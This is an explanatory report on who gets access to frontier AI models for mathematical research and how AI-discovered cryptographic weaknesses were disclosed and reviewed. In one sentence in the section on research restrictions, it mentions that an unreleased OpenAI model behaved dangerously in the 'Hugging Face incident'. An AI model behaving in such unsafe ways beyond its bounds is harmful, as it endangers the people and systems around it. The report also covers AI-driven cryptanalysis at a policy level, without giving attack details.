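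A foundation can invite applications from people an AI company has never met. On 15 October, the Simons Foundation, a major funder of mathematics, announced a $15 million programme with Anthropic and OpenAI, which each committed $5 million. NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* (2026) reports that the foundation will manage and award the money, partly through an open call for proposals. Anthropic's contribution includes computing and access to Claude. OpenAI said its contribution would fund workshops, conferences and special programmes, and that it would also provide models and computing to researchers the foundation supports. Neither company promised access to unreleased models in its announcement.

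The foundation can make access cheaper for the people it selects, but the companies still decide which models those people may use. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London, a member of the Association for Human Mathematics, told The Observer that no institution in her native Romania, or in most other countries, could apply to use the models. If the companies imposed that restriction, the foundation cannot remove it by choosing recipients more fairly.

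Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund* (2026) has wider eligibility rules. It offers $100,000 to $1 million to individuals and teams anywhere in the world, and requires them to make their code, data and results freely available. It still supported only about one in ten submissions in its first round. According to a press release from the Human Computation Institute, one of the winners, the fund received 280 submissions and supported 29 projects, even after its sponsor doubled the money to $18 million.

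Public computing would let researchers work without needing the companies' permission. Empire AI, a consortium of New York State research institutions launched in 2024, runs shared computers for AI research. Simons Foundation's *Funding Opportunity Available for Empire AI Projects* (2026) offers a total of $6 million for two-year programmes. On a system like this, mathematicians could run an open-weight model without sending their ideas to a developer, and no company could later withdraw the model.

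Researchers who relied on open models would have to accept much weaker ones. Martin Hairer told The Observer that open models are no substitute because they cannot compete with the most advanced ones. First Proof's October results support his view, since the one open-weight system solved nothing and cost about 55 times as much to run as GPT-6 Astra. Public computing is more promising for studying how models work, or for routine steps in a proof, than for competing with a company on an open problem.

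### How far $10 million goes

The $10 million from OpenAI and Anthropic also has to pay for workshops and conferences. If all of it went to computing at public prices, and each problem cost $3.60 as in First Proof, it would pay for about 2.8 million attempts at problems that people have already solved in a few pages, producing more answers than mathematicians could ever check.

Open problems are more expensive. OpenAI said it spent less than $2,000, at GPT-5.6 Sol token prices, on each of the ten results it announced in August. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it spent $2,000 on without solving them. At $2,000 each, $10 million would buy 5,000 attempts. If 9.3% succeeded, as in OpenAI's October release, they would solve about 465 problems at roughly $21,500 each.

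A second estimate comes from a released model, GPT-6 Astra, which solved two of the 68 problems in *FrontierMath Erdős* with a budget of $300 per problem. That is at most $10,200 per solution, so $10 million would pay for nearly 1,000 solutions. Two successes are too few to establish a reliable rate, and the two tests used different problems, but both estimates suggest hundreds of solved problems rather than a handful or tens of thousands.

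A few large projects would use up the money. Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens for a study of cryptographic weaknesses, according to Willison, and the fund could pay for 100 projects like that. But OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof would have cost about $6.5 million at public prices, leaving $3.5 million for everyone else. Truthout's *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations* (2026) puts the cost of OpenAI's effort at $15 million to $20 million, more than both companies' pledges combined.

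If the money were shared equally among the 7,200 people who had signed the Fields medallists' letter by mid-September, each would get about $1,390, less than the $2,000 needed for one attempt. But $1,390 would still pay for hundreds of runs on smaller problems, which would probably be more useful to most mathematicians than a share in the competition for a famous prize.

### Is a model like a particle collider?

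Bridson compared the strongest models with the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. A research board, advised by scientific committees, decides who may use the collider. An AI company could similarly reserve some of its computing for outside researchers and let an independent committee allocate it. Like the collider, the strongest models cost too much for a university to build, but scientists can judge which projects deserve time on them without owning them.

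Peer review would make sense only for large requests. If three experts each spent two hours on every one of 280 proposals, the reviews would take 1,680 hours. Reviewing a request to try a model on one lemma would take six hours of experts' time, which is worth far more than the $3.60 run. A committee could instead give every qualified researcher a small allowance and review only projects that need, say, $100,000 of computing.

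It would also have to work faster than most grant committees. The AI for Math Fund asked for abstracts by 30 March 2026 and planned to announce its decisions in August. Between those dates, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A collider stays useful for many years, but a model might be out of date before a mathematician who won time on it could start. So an award should cover a certain amount of computing on the strongest model available when the work begins.

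The comparison fails when the owner of the instrument also wants to make the discoveries. CERN does not keep a more powerful collider for a private team that competes with its visitors, but an AI company may have a stronger model than the one it offers. The company could also learn from a mathematician's proposal which problem they consider solvable and which method looks promising. OpenAI launched its agents on the Millennium Prize problems the day it heard a rumour, and a detailed research plan would have been far more useful to it than the rumour was.

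Some physicists already worry that AI labs will take ideas they hear and develop them with better models. Woit wrote that a workshop organised by theorists associated with OpenAI had panels for "academics only" because many participants feared this. Under peer review, those physicists would have to put the same ideas in writing.

A committee could reduce the danger by withholding proposals from the company. The company would also have to delete the researchers' prompts and results. It could promise not to pursue a proposed method for six months. Promising to avoid the whole problem would be less fair, because anyone could reserve a famous problem by applying to work on it. An outside auditor would need access to the company's logs to check that it had kept its promise, since its agents might reach the same method independently.

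The committee would also need a say in which model it allocates. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* explains why a company might keep its best model to itself. If one or two companies are far ahead, they can charge high prices for their models, but a company with only a narrow lead may earn more by using its best model to build products that rivals cannot match. Sam Altman rejected the idea in July, saying of such models, "I want to put that in everyone's hands". The article also considers this unlikely, because companies would lose much of their revenue from selling access. Still, a company could end a voluntary programme as soon as its commercial interests changed, whereas CERN answers to the governments that fund it.

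### Which restrictions make sense for pure research?

Developers restrict models partly to prevent misuse. This is a good reason to vet people who want help with dangerous biology, but a proof about the shape of abstract spaces is unlikely to hurt anyone. Cryptography is the main exception in mathematics. When OpenAI announced more than 100 solved problems in September, it said that mathematical discoveries could have a wide range of applications, and that it was still working out how to deploy these abilities more broadly. The Algorithmic Bridge's *You Won’t Have Access to the AI Frontier for Much Longer* argues that someone who learns of a mathematical breakthrough can use it with almost no further work, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still needs years of engineering.

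The exception is hard to confine to a few specialists. A model that is strong in number theory may also be good at attacking encryption, and Anthropic's $100,000 cryptography study cost no more than the smallest grant from the AI for Math Fund. A company could block requests about encryption in current use and let mathematicians use the model for other subjects, though its filters would sometimes block harmless number theory. This approach is consistent with Bridson's position, since he accepts secrecy about a method for breaking encryption but not about fundamental knowledge in general.

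Developers also worry that outsiders could steal or copy a model. A mathematician's account can be stolen like anyone else's, so this concern applies to pure research too. But mathematicians can send questions to a model that stays on the company's servers, and most don't need the deeper access that some safety evaluators want. An unreleased model may also behave dangerously, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face incident. A company could run the mathematicians' questions in a sandbox with no internet connection and return only the answers. These precautions would make access slower and less convenient, but they don't require a company to limit access to its own staff and friends.

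Computing power is scarce, so a company cannot give every mathematician unlimited time, but it can choose how to divide the time it gives to mathematics. Based on figures in The Indian Express, the 4,000 attempts behind OpenAI's October release used about 12,000 hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, assuming the failures took as long as the successes. The same computing power could have given 1,000 mathematicians 12 hours of model time each for problems of their own choosing.

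## How do companies and scientists coordinate when a result could do harm?

A mathematical result can do harm if it weakens cryptography, the methods that keep data secret and prove that a message or software update is genuine. These methods rely on problems that would take a computer far too long to solve. A weakness is a way to solve such a problem faster than the designers expected, but it may still be too slow to be a practical danger. If the best known attack on a system takes 2¹²⁸ steps, a computer doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 11 trillion years to complete it. A new attack that takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps would be about 268 million times faster, but the same computer would still need about 40,000 years.

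People who find a security flaw customarily tell those who can fix it before telling the public. This custom, called coordinated disclosure, gives developers time to assess the flaw and prepare a response, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*. Anthropic followed it after its researchers used Mythos Preview to find an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method that NIST was considering as a standard. According to the newsletter qtonicquantum, Anthropic told HAWK's authors in June 2026 and coordinated the public release with them. Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) on 28 July, and HAWK's authors withdrew it 17 hours later. HAWK was still only a candidate, so nobody had to repair anything.

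A programmer can often fix a software bug in days, but a weakness in widely used cryptography is much harder to deal with because the algorithm has to be replaced in every program and device that uses it. Dustin Moody, a cryptographer at NIST, said that past cryptographic transitions had taken 10 to 15 years, according to The Korea Times' *Why the race is on to protect encryption from AI and quantum computers* (2026).

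### The lattice papers

Governments and companies are replacing much of their cryptography because a large quantum computer could break it. NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, reporting results found by unreleased Claude models. One paper describes a theoretical quantum attack on some structured lattices, the kind that both standards use. The other three raised Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices, which are less efficient.

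Anthropic shared its findings privately with several cryptographers on 16 November, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. It also sent drafts to the US government. On 29 November, 21 cryptographers launched the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which advises on how to disclose a weakness and warn the people it affects. Several members had already seen the findings, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

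CIRG's members serve in a personal capacity. They include Dan Boneh of Stanford and Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins, and a few have ties to cryptocurrency companies, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). Steve Weis, an Anthropic engineer who drew attention to the group's website, said the group was independent of his company. Mediasat's *Cryptographers form a group to help respond if internet encryption is broken* (2026) noted that the website had no information on how the group would choose cases or publish findings, or on whether it had any formal authority.

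CIRG's *Initial Assessment*, published on the same day as the papers, concluded that the attack "falls far short" of breaking the NIST standards. The attack would need more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest versions. The result is important because it suggests that longer keys would add less security than cryptographers had believed. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether they can ever make it practical.

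The group advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography because a much smaller quantum computer could break the older systems. It recommended combining methods based on different mathematics and making each one easy to replace. It also urged NIST to standardise more varied alternatives. NIST announced on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

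### What the reviewers could check

Anthropic published a formalisation of its main claims in Lean, according to the Czech site Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*. As with any formal proof, experts still had to check the theorem's statement, as Green had pointed out in July in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). They also had to work out what a theorem about enormous lattices implied for the key sizes people use. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) warns that a formally verified proof may not have the security implications people attribute to it.

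Formal proofs could not help evaluate Anthropic's failed attacks. The company said it had found no better way to attack mainstream lattice systems with ordinary computers, or to attack the unstructured ones with quantum computers. CIRG considered this meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure, but the strength of that evidence depends on how hard Anthropic looked. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw. If a search that would find such a flaw half the time finds nothing, the chance falls to about 5%. If the search would find it only 5% of the time, the chance falls only to about 9.5%.

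CIRG therefore asked AI companies to share what they tried, which systems they failed to break and how much effort they put into each. Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* quotes the request. Chris Peikert, a member of the group, had made a similar request in an opinion article on 20 November. He also wanted companies to give academic cryptographers their strongest models and enough computing time to test them. AGMAI asks for failure counts so that readers can judge how capable a model is, but in cryptography a failed attack also provides evidence about the system under attack.

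### The withheld weaknesses

On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that discoveries by AI companies posed "a significant threat" to cryptography that protects sensitive information. In a separate statement with two other government bodies, it said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Both statements can be true because an adversary can collect encrypted data now and decrypt it years later. That evening, a group of technology companies urged everyone to adopt post-quantum cryptography as soon as possible. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed on "something" but could not give all the details, according to The Korea Times' *Big Tech sounds encryption alarm as AI fuels cryptosecurity fears* (2026).

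OpenAI and Anthropic gave a partial explanation in a joint statement on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, the companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

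The Record reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new, valid, and related to algorithms now in use. The joint statement names no independent scientist who has examined the work. Outside cryptographers cannot check whether the weaknesses are real, how serious they are, or whether the companies reported them as promptly as they say.

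Outsiders can at least watch what the companies do. Both have moved up their plans to replace their own cryptography, from several years away to the first half of 2027. This is expensive and disruptive, which suggests they believe their own warning, but it does not show that the warning is correct.

| | Lattice papers | Withheld weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Who knew before the public | Several outside cryptographers and the US government | The US government first, then at least the British cybersecurity agency |
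| Who published a scientific review | CIRG | Nobody so far |
| When review began | Two weeks before publication | Undisclosed |
| What reviewers received | Draft papers | Undisclosed |
| What the companies published | Four papers and formal proofs of the main claims | A short statement |
| What outsiders can check | The proofs and the estimated cost of the attack | Whether the companies replace their own cryptography on time |

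### Why cryptographers saw results earlier than mathematicians

OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof three days after its agents finished, and mathematicians had to begin assessing it in public. Cryptographers had two weeks with the lattice findings. The most obvious reason for the difference is that a cryptographic result can hurt people who have never heard of it. A company that publishes too early might help criminals, and it needs specialists to assess that danger. A solution to the Navier–Stokes problem leaves nobody with anything to repair, and the company can lose the credit by waiting, as OpenAI might have if Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved it first.

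Cryptographers also already had a custom to follow, and they generally want people to attack their systems. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT, another member of CIRG, told NPR that people trying to break cryptography with the best AI models "should be encouraged", because nothing else would make cryptography more trustworthy. Many mathematicians do not feel this way about companies trying to solve their open problems.

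But the lattice papers posed no immediate danger either. Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne saw "little reason to keep it secret for so long", according to The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption*. If he is right, the two weeks of review did little to protect anyone, but they let independent experts explain the result on the day it appeared. That would be just as useful in pure mathematics, so a company does not need a security reason to show specialists an important proof before announcing it.

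### What other fields could copy

CIRG would have been more useful if it had existed earlier. Because it launched amid rumours of a breakthrough, people took its launch as a sign that something terrible had happened. Knodel calls this ironic, since the group was meant to provide measured guidance. A standing panel that published every month, even when it had little to report, would not cause alarm just by meeting.

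Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It* proposes that independent groups issue short, dated assessments of what they know, what is still confidential and what people need to do. The European Space Agency did something similar in February 2025, when it put the chance of an asteroid hitting Earth in 2032 at 2.8%, then lowered it to 0.001% a week later. Readers could see that the estimate had changed because the astronomers had better data. A panel on AI results could revise its assessments in the same way.

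A panel in pure mathematics would have to be selective. At the cryptographers' pace of four papers every two weeks, it would need about seven years to review the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October. It could have a computer check the logic of formalised proofs and review only a few results whose meaning or importance was unclear. AGMAI could appoint specialists for this, though it currently only advises on publication.

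The panel would also need rules that CIRG had not published when it launched, especially on who chooses the cases. If only the companies can refer results to the panel, they can withhold any they don't want reviewed.

### The cost of secrecy and the case for delay

Science corrects mistakes faster when more people can look for them. In April 2024, the researcher Yilei Chen published a claimed quantum attack on lattices that would have been far more serious than Anthropic's. Other experts found an error in eight days, according to TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography*. In July 2026, according to the security company Keyfactor, Daniel Simon released a draft that threatened lattice cryptography, and three researchers refuted its argument about two weeks later. The few people allowed to read a secret report might have missed the same mistakes, and governments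 might have spent years acting on it.

Secrecy also makes it harder to decide which systems to trust. Peikert argued that uncertainty about what AI could do might lead people to abandon sound cryptography. Investors faced the same uncertainty. Anthropic's share price rose 15% amid rumours that its AI had broken RSA, one of the most widely used encryption methods, according to Metz, in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*. Bitcoin fell to a two-year low after the technology companies' warning. Companies that can gain from a rumour should not be the only ones able to correct it. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reported that Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received a draft of the lattice research, asked why it was left to "random folks like me" to reassure the public.

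Partial secrecy is also hard to keep. An MIT workshop in November had a session called "Understanding the Anthropic results". After the rumours spread, an organiser renamed it "Discussion", but the change only encouraged more rumours, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*.

Still, a practical attack on cryptography in use is a good reason to delay publication. Attackers could use the method the day it was published, while defenders might need years to replace the weak algorithm. The Straits Times' *'Don't panic'* reported that nobody raised a hand when a speaker at a specialist conference in Amsterdam on 3 December asked whose organisation had an emergency plan in case AI broke RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, another common method.

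Withholding a result works only until someone else makes the same discovery. If an adversary has a 20% chance of doing so each year, the secret has an 80% chance of lasting one year but only an 11% chance of lasting ten. Two companies have already found weaknesses separately, so others probably can too. Secrecy therefore helps defenders only if they act quickly, so the companies and the NSA were right to issue a warning even without details.

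Some officials and executives reportedly want companies to stop looking for weaknesses in encryption. The NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research, although they appear to be continuing, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The Standard, citing The Information, also reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using its models to attack encryption because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". The companies argue in a joint statement that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a strong argument if the companies can keep their findings secure, but adversaries who stole a finding would not need to make the discovery themselves.

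OpenAI and Anthropic could give scientists more assurance without revealing the weaknesses. They could let a few independent cryptographers examine the work in confidence and publish a short verdict on whether it is correct and how urgently people need to act. The NSA is a poor substitute for such a panel because it also gathers foreign intelligence, so it could benefit from knowing about a weakness that others don't.

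The companies could also publish a digital fingerprint of each full report now. When they released the reports, anyone could confirm that the text had existed when the fingerprint was published and had not changed since. They would need to mix random data into the fingerprint first. On 29 November, Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed on the lattice research, posted a fingerprint of the main paper's title without this precaution, and somebody had worked out the title by the next morning.
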